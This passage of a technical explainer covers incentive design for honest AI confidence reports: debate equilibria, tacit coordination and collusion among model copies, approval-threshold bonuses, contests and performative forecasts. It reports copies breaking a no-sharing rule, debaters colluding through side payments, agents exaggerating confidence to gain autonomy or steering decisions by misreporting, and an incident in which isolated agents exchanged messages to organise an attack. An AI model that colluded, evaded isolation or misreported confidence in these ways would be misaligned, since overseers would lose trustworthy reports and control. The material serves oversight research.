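Another reason the formal guarantees don't cover debaters that act together is that they apply only to equilibria. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a protocol as successful if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) likewise requires honesty when both debaters are playing their best responses. But two debaters at an equilibrium could still both do better by changing strategy together.

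Suppose the critic has found a real flaw in the code, and shipping it is worth 0.3 points to each debater for some reason outside the game. If the critic stays silent, it loses the debate instead of winning it and gives up 2 points to gain 0.3, so acting alone, it reports the flaw. But silence would make the two debaters 0.6 points better off together. The explainer gains 2.3 points from the critic's silence, so both benefit if it can somehow transfer between 1.7 and 2.3 points to the critic.

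Larger stakes help only if the debaters can't make such side payments. If the winner gets 10 points and the loser gets −10, the critic loses 20 points by staying silent, but the explainer gains 20 and can use them to compensate the critic. A team that uses zero-sum rewards should therefore look for any way one debater could compensate the other, including favors in later debates. Myopic debaters would not respond to promises of later favors.

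The argument for equilibrium may fail when the debaters are copies of one model, because it assumes that an agent can change its own strategy while the other's stays the same. A copy might instead reason that the other copy will make the same decision it does. It would then compare a debate in which both are honest with one in which both are dishonest. If the debaters' roles are symmetric, each expects a reward of zero in both cases, so the reward gives it no reason to choose honesty.

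A debater may also have aims that don't conflict with winning. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that debaters rewarded for a correct verdict can still choose among winning arguments to serve such aims.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proves that making the debaters opponents can also be worse for learning than having them cooperate. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) presents a cooperative design in which both debaters aim to give the judge information about the right answer that the judge lacks. This removes their reason to hide useful evidence, but if the measure of information is flawed, both debaters benefit from exploiting the same flaw.

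Researchers disagree about how serious a threat collusion is. Eric Drexler, in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, argues that developers can readily avoid collusion among question-answering AI systems, even superintelligent ones. The difficulty of avoiding it depends partly on how similar the systems are and how well they coordinate without communicating.

### How well models coordinate without communicating

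Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city or a color. Some only had to give a valid answer. Others were told they would be rewarded for giving the same answer as another participant, or a different one. The table shows how often two people, or two independent runs of the same model, gave the same answer.

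| Instruction | People | Copies of one model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match the other participant | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from the other participant | 4% | 27% |

The models were much better than people at matching the other participant's choice and much worse at differing from it. Telling them that the other participant was an identical copy made little difference. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues tested more than 20 models on similar games. The models often coordinated as well as people or better, but they did badly when the obvious choice depended on subtle cultural knowledge. Models from the same family coordinated better than mixed groups. Longer reasoning did not improve coordination in the two models on which the researchers tested it.

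These results matter most for payments that reward agreement. Under peer prediction, copies can earn points by giving the same uninformative answer, and they already tend to do this without any incentive. Multi-task peer prediction solves only part of the problem, because copies may also react alike to irrelevant details of a claim. Arbitrage against separate Brier scores is harder to coordinate without communicating, because A must know B's belief to find the right compromise, and each must trust the other to report it.

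*More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava et al., 2026) tested whether copies of a model would break an explicit rule against cooperation. The copies took a quiz in which each lacked some of the answers. The rules forbade sharing answers, but the copies had a place to leave text for one another. Averaged over five open models, a copy that lacked an answer got it from another copy 17% of the time with 2 copies, 39% with 16 and 56% with 128. With 128 copies, the rate ranged from 13% for one model to 93% for another.

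The researchers also tested 14 models in groups of 16 copies, with and without the rule. The rule reduced sharing in eight models, made no difference in four and increased it in two. Even with the rule, two of the models got a missing answer from another copy 62% and 73% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 55% of the time without the rule and never with it. Two newer Claude models almost never shared in either case. More capable models did not collude more overall.

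Adding more copies of one model therefore made this kind of collusion more common, so a large group is not a safeguard in itself. The experiment shows how the models tend to behave, but it did not use a scoring rule or train them to collude, so it does not show what they would learn to do for a reward.

Qiu and colleagues come closer to testing collusion against a score. They ran peer-prediction experiments with four copies of one model, and the 7-billion-parameter expert favored deceptive answers when at least half the copies were deceptive.

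A much smaller expert, with 360 million parameters, did better, generally scoring honest answers higher, although the results were mixed when three of the four copies were deceptive. The researchers also compared each participant's score with what it would have earned by switching between honesty and deception while the others stayed the same. With the small expert, honesty earned more overall regardless of how many others were deceptive, so a single colluder would usually have gained by switching to honesty. However, the deceptive copies were following a prompt, not coordinating their lies to raise the score. Qiu and colleagues say that guarantees against collusion need further research.

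### What a team can check

The most direct check is to run each explainer separately on the same evidence, record its probability, and compare these probabilities, including how far apart they are, with the ones the explainers report as a group. If A and B report 0.5 and 0.9 alone but both report 0.7 together, the team should ask why they changed their reports. Honest explainers that have pooled their evidence should be able to identify the items that changed their forecasts, and the new forecasts should be more accurate. If the evidence is independent and the claim started at even odds, pooling should bring both forecasts to 0.9, not 0.7.

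The team can also use the isolated reports to measure the incentive to collude. Under separate Brier scores, if the agents all report the average of their isolated reports, their combined score improves by the sum of the squared distances between those reports and the average. The team can calculate this gain for each claim and check whether reports converge more when the gain is larger.

The agents must actually be isolated, though. Tan, Olhava and colleagues recount that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were "meant to be fully isolated from one ..." found a way to exchange messages and used it to organize an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

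Using different model families makes silent coordination harder. Ballestero and colleagues found that pairs of different models gave the same answer 36% of the time without any incentive, compared with 58% for copies of one model. Tan, Olhava and colleagues found that groups divided equally between two models shared fewer answers than two single-model groups did on average. The difference was 15 percentage points with four copies in total and 6 points with 16. Mixing models doesn't remove the risk, since 36% is still more than twice the rate for people.

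The third check is to plant claims whose answers the team already knows. If several agents confidently give the same wrong answer to such a claim, they either share an error or have agreed on the answer, and the team should not count their answers as independent evidence. Made-up facts can help distinguish a shared error from an agreement. Tan, Olhava and colleagues generated their quiz answers at random, so no copy could have learned one in training, and a correct answer from a copy that had not been given it was strong evidence of sharing.

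In a debate, the team can plant flaws and compare how often the critic reports them when working alone and when facing the explainer. If the critic reports 80% of the flaws alone but only 60% in debate, something about the debate is reducing its reporting. A test with about 80 planted flaws in each condition would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size.

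## Confidence reports that also win approval or prizes

Even without collusion, an explainer may have a reason to misreport if its stated probability earns it something besides the score. Stating a high probability may get its code shipped, let it act without waiting for a person, or put it at the top of a ranking. The guarantee of honesty assumes that no such rewards exist, yet teams create them on purpose. For example, *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) describes a system that acts on answers with confidence above a threshold and sends the rest to a person for review.

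### A bonus for clearing a threshold

Suppose the explainer earns its Brier score plus a bonus of 0.05 for any report of at least 0.8. An explainer whose belief q is below 0.8 has two sensible options. It can report honestly and give up the bonus, or it can report exactly 0.8, since any higher number would cost more and earn the same bonus. Raising its report to 0.8 lowers its expected Brier score by the squared gap, so it exaggerates whenever

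(0.8 − q)² < 0.05, which means q > 0.8 − √0.05 ≈ 0.576.

Every explainer with a belief between about 0.576 and 0.8 therefore reports 0.8, and all the others report honestly. If beliefs are spread evenly over that range, only 69% of the claims with exaggerated confidence are true. A bonus of 0.05 points can move a report by more than 0.2 because small lies barely reduce the expected score.

Multiplying the Brier score by b narrows the band of exaggerators to a width of √(0.05/b).

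| Stake b | Lowest belief that leads to a report of 0.8 | Width of the band |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.576 | 0.224 |
| 4 | 0.688 | 0.112 |
| 25 | 0.755 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 0.778 | 0.022 |

Quadrupling the stake only halves the band, and no finite stake removes it. Getting the width down to 0.01 takes a stake of 500.

### How false reports can lead to the right decisions

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, ask how a team should set its approval rule if it knows that agents will respond in this way. In their model, an agent wants to take an action and privately knows the probability that it will succeed. The agent's payoff is a strictly proper score for its report, multiplied by b, plus a fixed value v if the team approves the action. The team can't change the score, but it chooses the approval rule, which gives the chance of approval for each possible report,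 and announces it in advance. It wants to approve every action whose probability of success is above its break-even point, and no others.

They first prove that the best approval rule is never a straight line if v is small enough for perfect sorting to be possible. Suppose the team approves each action with a probability equal to the report. With a Brier score, b = 1 and v = 0.05, every agent adds 0.025 to its report, unless that would take it past 1. This does little harm, because the team can subtract the 0.025. But the rule sorts badly, since it approves about a third of the actions with a 30% chance of success. The team's best rule approves everything above the break-even point and nothing below it, which requires a jump or a sharp bend, and such a rule makes some agents misreport.

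Their second main result is that these false reports need not lead to any wrong decisions. Suppose the break-even point is 0.8, v is 0.05 and b is 5. If the team approves reports of 0.8 or more, agents with beliefs down to 0.7 will clear the bar. It should instead put the bar where an agent with a belief of exactly 0.8 would lose as much by exaggerating as it would gain from approval:

5 × (bar − 0.8)² = 0.05, so the bar is 0.8 + √0.01 = 0.9.

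An agent with a belief below 0.8 would have to exaggerate by more than 0.1 to reach the bar of 0.9. The expected scoring penalty would exceed the value of approval, so the agent reports honestly and the team turns it down. Agents with beliefs between 0.8 and 0.9 all report 0.9, and those above 0.9 report honestly. The team therefore approves exactly the actions it wants to approve, even though every report from agents between 0.8 and 0.9 is false. Similarly, the original bar of 0.8, with a bonus of 0.05 and a stake of 1, would be exactly right for a team whose break-even point was 0.576.

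Lovén and Tarkoma prove that such a bar works for every strictly proper score, however the agents' beliefs are distributed. The formula is

bar = break-even point + √(v/b)

for the Brier score, and other scores need their own calculation. With a log score, b = 1 and v = 0.05, the bar for a break-even point of 0.8 would be about 0.905.

The approval rule doesn't need a sharp cutoff. In the Brier example, the chance of approval can rise in a straight line from 0 at a report of 0.85 to 1 at a report of 0.9 without changing the decisions. If it rises more gently, some agents just above the break-even point will choose reports too low to guarantee approval. The resulting loss is small at first because it grows with the cube of the reduction in slope.

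If approval is too valuable, the bar would have to be above 1. This happens with the Brier score at b = 1, where the formula gives 1.02. The team can then approve only reports of 1, and only 80% of the time. For an agent with a belief of 0.8, that reduces the expected value of approval to 0.04, which equals the expected score it loses by claiming certainty. Agents with beliefs above 0.8 apply for approval and the others don't, but the team loses a fifth of the good actions. The log score never has this problem, because an agent that isn't certain would expect an infinite loss from claiming certainty.

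In practice, the weak point is v, because a team that trains a model with several rewards may not know the value of approval to the model. If the team sets the bar at 0.9 and v is actually 0.1, agents with beliefs as low as 0.76 will get through. If v is only 0.025, the team will reject actions with probabilities between 0.80 and 0.83 that it should have approved. The theoretical model also covers only a single decision about one yes-or-no outcome.

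### Helpfulness, calibration and autonomy

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, add the agent's choice of action. Suppose a coding agent's best repair for a bug has a 0.6 chance of working, and the team lets it act alone only if it reports at least 0.8. It can propose the best repair, report 0.6 and wait for a person, which gives up autonomy. It can propose the same repair but report 0.8, which gives up calibration. Or it can make a smaller, less useful change that is 95% likely to work and report 0.95, which gives up helpfulness. By their theorem, no agent can maximize all three at once if, on some tasks, the best action's chance of success is below the threshold for acting alone.

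Put this way, the theorem is nearly obvious, since an honest report of 0.6 doesn't meet a threshold of 0.8. It matters more when combined with the result about approval rules, which this paper also proves for the Brier score. A team can't avoid the problem by finding a cleverer approval rule, because the rule that sorts best also makes agents exaggerate. The bonus can also be unintentional. If a reward model trained on human preferences gives higher marks to confident answers, adding a Brier score to the training reward creates the same conflict.

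"Calibration" here means that each report equals the agent's real probability for that task. The usual statistical test is weaker. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 0.95 chance of success, half have a 0.65 chance, and it reports 0.8 for all of them. It succeeds on 80% of them, so it passes the test and every report clears the approval threshold, but the reports don't show the team which tasks are riskier.

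Exaggeration that does show up in success rates takes time to detect. By the paper's bound, about 600 settled claims are enough to detect an average exaggeration of 0.1 with error rates of 5%, and about 15,000 are enough for 0.02. Many reports exactly at the threshold are a quicker warning sign, but they don't reveal which reports are exaggerated.

Lovén and colleagues looked for this pile in an experiment with Qwen-2.5-7B, a small language model, on 100 questions about arithmetic, facts and code. The model answered each question up to 32 times. A program then selected one answer, using a Brier score against the known truth plus a bonus if the answer's confidence was above a threshold. The researchers first asked the model to state its confidence as a number, but it gave 100% for 93% of the selected answers and 95% for the rest, whether or not they were right. So they instead used the average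 probability that the model gave to the words it produced.

Without the bonus, choosing the best of 32 answers halved the average squared error of the confidence figures. With the largest bonus, the error was 41% higher than without one. On questions where the model's success rate was below a threshold of 0.7, 66% of the selected answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% when the program made no selection. The pattern was the same for two other small models.

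This confirms the arithmetic more than it tests behavior, because the researchers wrote the bonus into the selection formula and answers just above the threshold were bound to do well. No model learned to exaggerate. The result does show that a team can produce distorted confidence by choosing among a model's answers, without any training.

### Whether the team needs a decision or a number

If the team uses the report only to decide whether to approve an action, it can accept false reports. It should estimate what approval is worth to the agent, raise the approval threshold accordingly, and check whether the actions it approves succeed as often as they should. It should also keep the reported number away from anyone who might take it literally. Lovén and Tarkoma give three cases where the number itself matters. Someone else may act on it, as when a clinician reads a triage score. The team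 may average it with other forecasts, and averaging doesn't cancel an exaggeration that all the forecasts share. Or it may determine a price, such as an insurance premium.

In those cases, the team needs to remove the agent's stake in approval. One way is to have one model act and another state the confidence, and to reward the second only for accuracy. Lovén and colleagues show that this restores honest reports, as long as the second model knows as much about the action as the first. The trained scoring component in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* is a practical step in this direction, because it learns from examples of right and wrong answers. Noisy estimates from such a component can still let some bad actions through when they fall near the threshold.

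Another way is to reduce the agent's reward when it wins approval. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that an honest mechanism for this problem must give the agent a proper score minus exactly what approval is worth to it. They doubt that a team could make this deduction for an AI agent whose rewards were already fixed.

When the team itself awards the bonus, it can make the bonus depend on whether the claim holds. With a break-even point of 0.8, it could add 0.05 if an approved claim holds and subtract 0.20 if it fails. An explainer then expects to gain from approval only if its belief is above 0.8. This makes the bonus a proper score, so adding it to the Brier score leaves honest reporting strictly best. This doesn't help if the agent values approval for some other reason.

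*Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight* (Lovén, 2026) studies agents whose only reward is the score. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, as it is under any strictly proper rule. The new result is a safety margin against one kind of misreport, in which the agent overstates or understates how well informed it is. In a model where the outcome has two to four dimensions, the forces that favor this misreport are at most about 73% as strong as those that oppose it. With six or seven dimensions, the bound failed at every setting that Lovén sampled, although honesty remained the best strategy. The margin doesn't protect against an approval bonus, because the analysis excludes rewards outside the score, and even a slight bonus changes the best report.

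### Advisers with stakes the team doesn't know

A raised bar works because the team knows how much the agent wants approval. In *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, Wüthrich, York and Parkes consider several advisers whose outside interests can favor either higher or lower reports. In their example, a city asks experts how likely a flood is and invests in barriers in proportion to their average answer. An expert with ties to a construction company wants a high figure, while one whose property would lose value wants a low one.

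They prove that no payment scheme with a finite budget can guarantee the decision that honest reports would have produced, unless the decision ignores the advisers altogether. For the flood barriers, the worst-case error is at least roughly

(total outside stakes / budget) × (slope² / number of advisers),

where the slope is how much the investment rises with the average forecast. Doubling the budget halves this error, and halving the slope divides it by four, at the price of making the city respond less to good advice. A payment scheme that concentrates its incentives where the decision is most sensitive comes close to this limit for a family of decision rules that includes this one. Adding advisers also reduces the error, but if the budget stays the same, each has less reason to do careful work.

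Bribes are easier to deal with than an adviser's own interests, because a briber will pay only if the bribe is worth it. If the budget for rewarding accuracy is large enough relative to what the briber could gain, no bribe is profitable, and the reports lead to the intended decision. This gives an AI team a reason to spend more on rewarding accuracy where a small change in a report would change the team's decision.

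### Contests with one winner

Prizes distort confidence reports even when nobody acts on the reports. Suppose the team runs several explainers on the same claims and keeps only the one with the best score. Each explainer then has an incentive to finish first rather than to maximize its expected score.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of two forecasters competing for a prize, who believe that an event has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster considers 20% likely. By reporting 0.95 instead, the first forecaster would win if the event happens, which they consider 80% likely. In 2017, the winner of a contest to predict college basketball results said that he had modeled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched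 for the entry most likely to win a prize.

*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) analyzes forecasters who care about both their score and their rank. They typically push their reports toward 0 or 1. This can make someone with well-calibrated beliefs look overconfident, so a team that sees extreme reports should check how it rewards them before concluding that the model is overconfident. Lichtendahl and Winkler also show how a decision maker can correct for the exaggeration, but this requires knowing how competitive the forecasters are.

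Changing the scoring rule doesn't solve the problem, because Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best strategy if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. A contest has finitely many possible winners, but a forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest reports must do as well as the honest one.

Their solution is to draw the winner at random, with better scores giving better odds. It adapts the Kilgour–Gerchak rule for paying agents relative to each other, from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004). With n forecasters and Brier scores between 0 and 1, each one's chance of winning is

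(1 + own score − average score of the others) / n.

These chances always add up to 1, and each rises in proportion to the forecaster's own score, so honest reporting gives a forecaster the best chance of winning. In the example, the forecaster who believes 0.8 has a 50.5% chance of winning by reporting 0.8 and a 49.4% chance by reporting 0.95.

The drawback, as those numbers also show, is that the draw on a single claim is nearly a coin toss. Even so, under mild conditions, no other honest contest between two forecasters on one event picks the more accurate forecaster more often. With many events, Witkowski and colleagues hold a separate draw for each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most draws. The chance of choosing the best forecaster approaches 1 as the number of events grows. Honesty is guaranteed only if learning about one event wouldn't change a forecaster's beliefs about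 the others. Claims about different functions in the same program may not meet this condition, since a single faulty library can break many of the functions.

### People who dislike risk

Proper scoring rules are designed for agents that care only about their average payment. Many people prefer a safer payment even if its average is lower, and this preference draws their reports toward the middle when they act as judges or critics. Suppose a judge's satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. With a belief of 0.8 and a payment equal to the Brier score, this judge does best to report about 0.74. Compared with reporting 0.8, this lowers the payment slightly if the claim is true and raises it by more if the claim is false.

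Economists have tried to solve this by paying in lottery tickets. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, by Hossain and Okui, the score determines the chance of winning a fixed prize. The judge either wins or doesn't, so attitude to risk no longer matters, and a judge who wants the best chance of the prize should report honestly.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people report probabilities truthfully. They told students the probability that a computer would pick a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked them to report that probability for a chance to win $8, so any other answer was an error. These are the chances of winning when the probability of red is 0.8.

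| Report for red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 lowers the expected score by only one percentage point. It also looks attractive to someone comparing the two middle columns, because it loses 5 points if the urn is red and gains 15 if it is blue.

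Students who saw these numbers made errors more than 40% of the time, and only 15% were consistently truthful, according to the 2020 working paper *Belief Elicitation*. Most errors were toward the middle. Students who saw no numbers made far fewer errors, with no systematic bias. In another group, errors were rare at first but became more common as feedback after each round revealed the payments. A calculator that worked out the overall chance removed the pull toward the middle but left many errors. When Danz and colleagues dropped the question about beliefs and offered a choice among the pairs of chances, most people still didn't choose the best pair. A replication report reanalyzed the data and confirmed the bias toward the middle.

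The bias can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, which had found that men's greater overconfidence helped explain why they entered more tournaments than women. The result held when participants didn't see the numerical incentives, but the gender gap in confidence disappeared when they did.

A team that pays human judges in lottery tickets should therefore leave out the table of chances and tell them, truthfully, that an honest report gives them the best chance of winning. It should also test whether the lottery improves the reports enough to justify using it. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes a comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon in which elaborate payment methods did not always produce better answers online than asking people without paying them for accuracy. Mixing in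 a few questions with known probabilities would show whether a team's own judges shift their reports toward the middle of the scale.

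## Agents that influence or choose what is scored

An explainer whose only goal is a high score may still do best by misreporting if it can affect what the team scores it on. Its forecast may change the outcome, or it may steer the team toward an action whose result is easy to predict. If it also picks the answer that its confidence refers to, it may deliberately pick a wrong one.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

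Suppose the team asks the explainer how likely it is to finish a security fix by Friday, then announces the answer. If the probability is high, other people plan around Friday, which puts pressure on the team to finish. Assume that when the announced probability is q, the team finishes on time with probability 0.3 + 0.6q. A forecast that changes the probability of the event it predicts is called a performative prediction.

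Only a forecast of 0.75 is self-consistent, because 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.75. But the expected Brier loss is

(0.3 + 0.6q)(1 − q)² + (0.7 − 0.6q)q² = 0.3 − 0.2q².

The expected loss falls as q rises, so the explainer announces 1, although the team then finishes on time with probability 0.9. The explainer's expected loss is then 0.10, compared with 0.19 for the self-consistent forecast.

To see why, let p be the probability of finishing on time once the forecast q is public. The expected loss is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², as for any Brier forecast, but the explainer now also influences the first term, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is. Announcing 1 instead of 0.75 adds 0.01 to the second term but cuts the first from 0.19 to 0.09. The log score penalizes false certainty too heavily for 1 to be the best forecast, but the best forecast is still about 0.95, which overstates the resulting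 probability of 0.87.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that under every strictly proper rule, the optimal forecast is sometimes not self-consistent, even when exactly one self-consistent forecast exists. They also show that this is typical, because if the effect of the forecast is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between the extremes is both optimal and self-consistent.

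The size of the distortion depends on the influence of the forecast, meaning how much p changes per unit of q (0.6 in the example), and on the curve G behind the scoring rule. For a best forecast strictly between 0 and 1, setting the derivative of the expected score to zero gives

q − p = influence × G′(q) / G″(q).

For the Brier score, the right-hand side is influence × (q − 0.5), so the announced and actual probabilities differ by at most half the influence. This limit also holds when the best forecast is 0 or 1. The table shows the best forecast under the Brier score when the self-consistent forecast is 0.75.

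| Influence | Best forecast | Resulting probability | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.975 | 0.025 |

The gap shrinks again when the influence is strong, because the outcome then follows the forecast. The gap can therefore be small even when the explainer has changed the probability of the outcome. In the last row, the forecast is nearly accurate because the explainer has raised that probability from 0.75 to 0.975.

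In simulations with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found cases that reach the limit for any influence up to 0.5. At 0.5, the gap is 25 percentage points. They also simulated 948 random situations with five outcomes under the quadratic score. The average straight-line distance from the best forecast was 0.10 to the probabilities it produced and 0.15 to the self-consistent forecast.

### Making self-consistent forecasts pay

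The formula for the gap implies that a designer can shrink it by choosing a curve with a small slope relative to its bend. If G is proportional to e^(Kq), the ratio G′/G″ is 1/K everywhere, so a large enough K makes the gap as small as desired. However, keeping the gap below 0.01 with an influence of 0.6 takes K = 60. The penalty for a small lie is then about 22,000 times as large at a belief of 2/3 as at a belief of 1/2, so a model in training would learn almost nothing about the lower probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule this accurate has stakes that vary exponentially. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

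Accuracy may not be enough in any case, because several forecasts can be self-consistent. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts the probability of a bank run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be accurate if published. The exponential rule gives the highest score to 0.9, so the AI would help to cause the run while reporting honestly. A mirror-image rule would favor 0.1, but the designer would have to know which outcome is better.

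Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, instead remove the reward for predictability. Suppose the team announces the same forecast q for n similar projects, and a share m of them finish on time. The explainer pays a penalty of

(m − q)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

The second term corrects for chance variation in m, so the penalty averages (p − q)², which is zero only for a self-consistent forecast. With a forecast of 0.75 and 8 of 10 projects on time, the penalty is −0.015, so a single batch can slightly raise the explainer's score. The method works with as few as two projects, but they must have the same probability of success and respond to the forecast in the same way. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and constructs a simple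 class of rules that remove the incentive to manipulate.

Training can also avoid the incentive. Suppose the team trains the explainer on the outcomes that followed its last forecast, treats those outcomes as fixed, and repeats. The forecast moves from 0.5 to 0.6, then to 0.66, and eventually to 0.75, but no step rewards the explainer for changing the outcome.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists ways a model might exploit its influence on the outcomes it forecasts. It might search through possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score, or developers might keep whichever models score best after deployment. A model trained only on historical data might also behave this way once it knows that its forecasts affect outcomes. Hudson doubts that training only on outcomes the model can't affect will produce the right behavior on outcomes it can.

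An explainer scored against a judge's verdict has the same kind of influence, because its text helps to determine the verdict.

### Advice about which action to take

A forecast often affects the outcome only through what someone does in response. The team can then ask for a separate forecast for each possible action. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a forecast of many infections in an epidemic leads to social distancing and therefore few infections, while a forecast of few leads to many, so no single forecast can be right. A forecast of many infections without distancing and few with it is right whatever the government does.

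The team takes only one action, so it can never check the forecasts for the other actions. Suppose it can apply repair A, which has a 0.5 chance of fixing a bug, or repair B, which has a 0.25 chance. It applies whichever repair has the higher forecast and pays the Brier score for that forecast.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Team applies | Expected Brier score | Chance of a fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
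| 0.5 | 0.25 | A | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | B | 0.81 | 0.25 |

The explainer understates A's chance of success so that the team will choose B, whose result is easier to predict. Its forecast for B is honest and well calibrated, and nobody discovers the lie because the team never tries A. The explainer would do even better if the team chose a repair that was certain to fail, because it could predict the failure and get a perfect score of 1. The example is adapted from a 2010 paper by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who proved that no strictly proper rule exists for a team that always picks the best-looking action.

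The team can fix this by sometimes taking the other action. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) characterizes all the proper rules for this setting and shows that a strictly proper one exists whenever every action has some chance of being chosen, whatever the explainer reports. If the team applies the better-looking repair 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time, it can divide each score by the probability of choosing that action, as with unequal audit rates. The explainer's expected reward is then the sum of the expected scores for the two repairs. The explainer can't raise this sum by steering the choice, and understating A at 0.2 now lowers it by 0.09.

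But randomizing means the team applies the worse repair one time in ten. If it lowers that rate to one in a thousand, it must multiply the rare scores by 1,000, which makes the payments very noisy. Hudson also points out that people often can't commit to a terrible action, however small the probability.

### Giving the adviser a stake in success

The team could also reward the explainer when the chosen repair works. One rule from Othman and Sandholm, which Chen and Kash also derive, awards 1 point for a working repair and subtracts the squared gap between forecast and outcome. An honest explainer that gives the repair a probability p of working expects a score of p − p(1 − p) = p². That is 0.25 for repair A and 0.06 for repair B, so the explainer no longer gains by steering the team to B.

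In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study how much information such payments can elicit when an expert recommends an action and predicts its outcome, and the decision maker always follows the recommendation. They prove that, apart from the recommendation itself, a proper payment can give a strict incentive for honesty about only one feature of the outcome, its expected value to the decision maker. Rewarding accuracy about other features, such as the spread of possible outcomes, would favor actions that are easy to predict. For example, suppose the best action leads to one of four outcomes with equal probability, and a bad action always leads to the same bad outcome. Their version of the quadratic score pays the expert 0.25 on average for recommending the best action and 1 for the bad one.

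They show that every proper payment of this kind amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. For example, the rule with an expected payment of p² is equivalent to selling shares that pay 1 if the repair works, at a price that rises steadily from 0 as the expert buys more and reaches 0.5 after one share. An expert that believes A has a 0.5 chance of working buys exactly one share for a total of 0.25. It gains 0.75 if the repair works and loses 0.25 if it doesn't. The number of shares the expert buys reveals its belief, and owning them makes it want the best repair. With several experts, none should be able to bet against the project, since that would give them a reason to recommend a repair likely to fail.

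This approach requires the team to put a number on how good each outcome is. That's easy for a bug that is either fixed or not, but much harder for a change that affects speed, security and readability. If the numbers are wrong, the expert will still recommend whatever maximizes them.

Boeken and colleagues show how to also get a full forecast when no two actions are close in expected value. Suppose the team knows that the expected values of any two repairs differ by more than 0.2. It can pay 1 for a working repair plus 0.2 times the Brier score. The Brier part is too small to change which repair the explainer recommends, but it makes an honest forecast for that repair strictly best for the explainer.

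A payment that works for one adviser can fail in a market. Chen and Kash give an example in which the current forecasts are 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B, but a trader believes the correct values are 0.8 and 0.75. If the trader corrects B to 0.75, the team still applies A and the trader earns nothing. If the trader instead reports 0.81 for B, the team applies B and the trader expects to earn about 0.20 for improving on the forecast of 0.3. A later trader with the same beliefs earns nothing by changing B back to 0.75. Market scoring rules are therefore risky when the final forecasts decide which action a team takes.

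### Joint scoring rules

Hudson's joint scoring rules don't require random actions or a numerical value for each outcome. Two or more agents each forecast the result of every action. The team takes an action, and each agent receives its own score for that action minus the average score of the others. This equals the Kilgour–Gerchak payment up to a constant factor. If a predictable action raises all the agents' scores equally, the gain cancels out. Hudson notes that the effect of making outcomes less predictable also cancels out.

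The team also needs a rule for choosing an action when the explainers disagree. In the main version, it believes the most favorable forecast for each action and takes the action that then looks best. Suppose two explainers both understate repair A at 0.2, so the team applies B and each explainer earns zero. If one of them switches to the honest forecast of 0.5, the team applies A, and that explainer beats the other by 0.09 on average. Exaggerating also loses to honesty. If one explainer gives B a probability of 0.9, the team applies B, and an explainer that honestly says 0.25 wins by 0.42 on average.

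Hudson's main theorem is that it is an equilibrium for all the agents to be honest, and that in every equilibrium the team takes its preferred action and all the agents forecast that action honestly. The guarantee is weaker for the other actions, because an agent loses nothing by lying modestly about an action the team doesn't take. A large lie, however, gives its rivals a reason to get that action chosen, which would expose the lie. If the team wants honest forecasts for several actions, it can choose randomly among those it would be willing to take, so that it never risks a terrible one.

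Symmetric rules treat all outcomes and agents alike, so they don't need to specify the team's values. A second theorem shows that any symmetric rule with the same guarantee must be zero-sum. Hudson concludes that such incentives are very unlikely to arise by accident.

The team can handle a long list of actions by asking what would happen if it chose from each half, keeping the better half and repeating until one action remains. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 actions.

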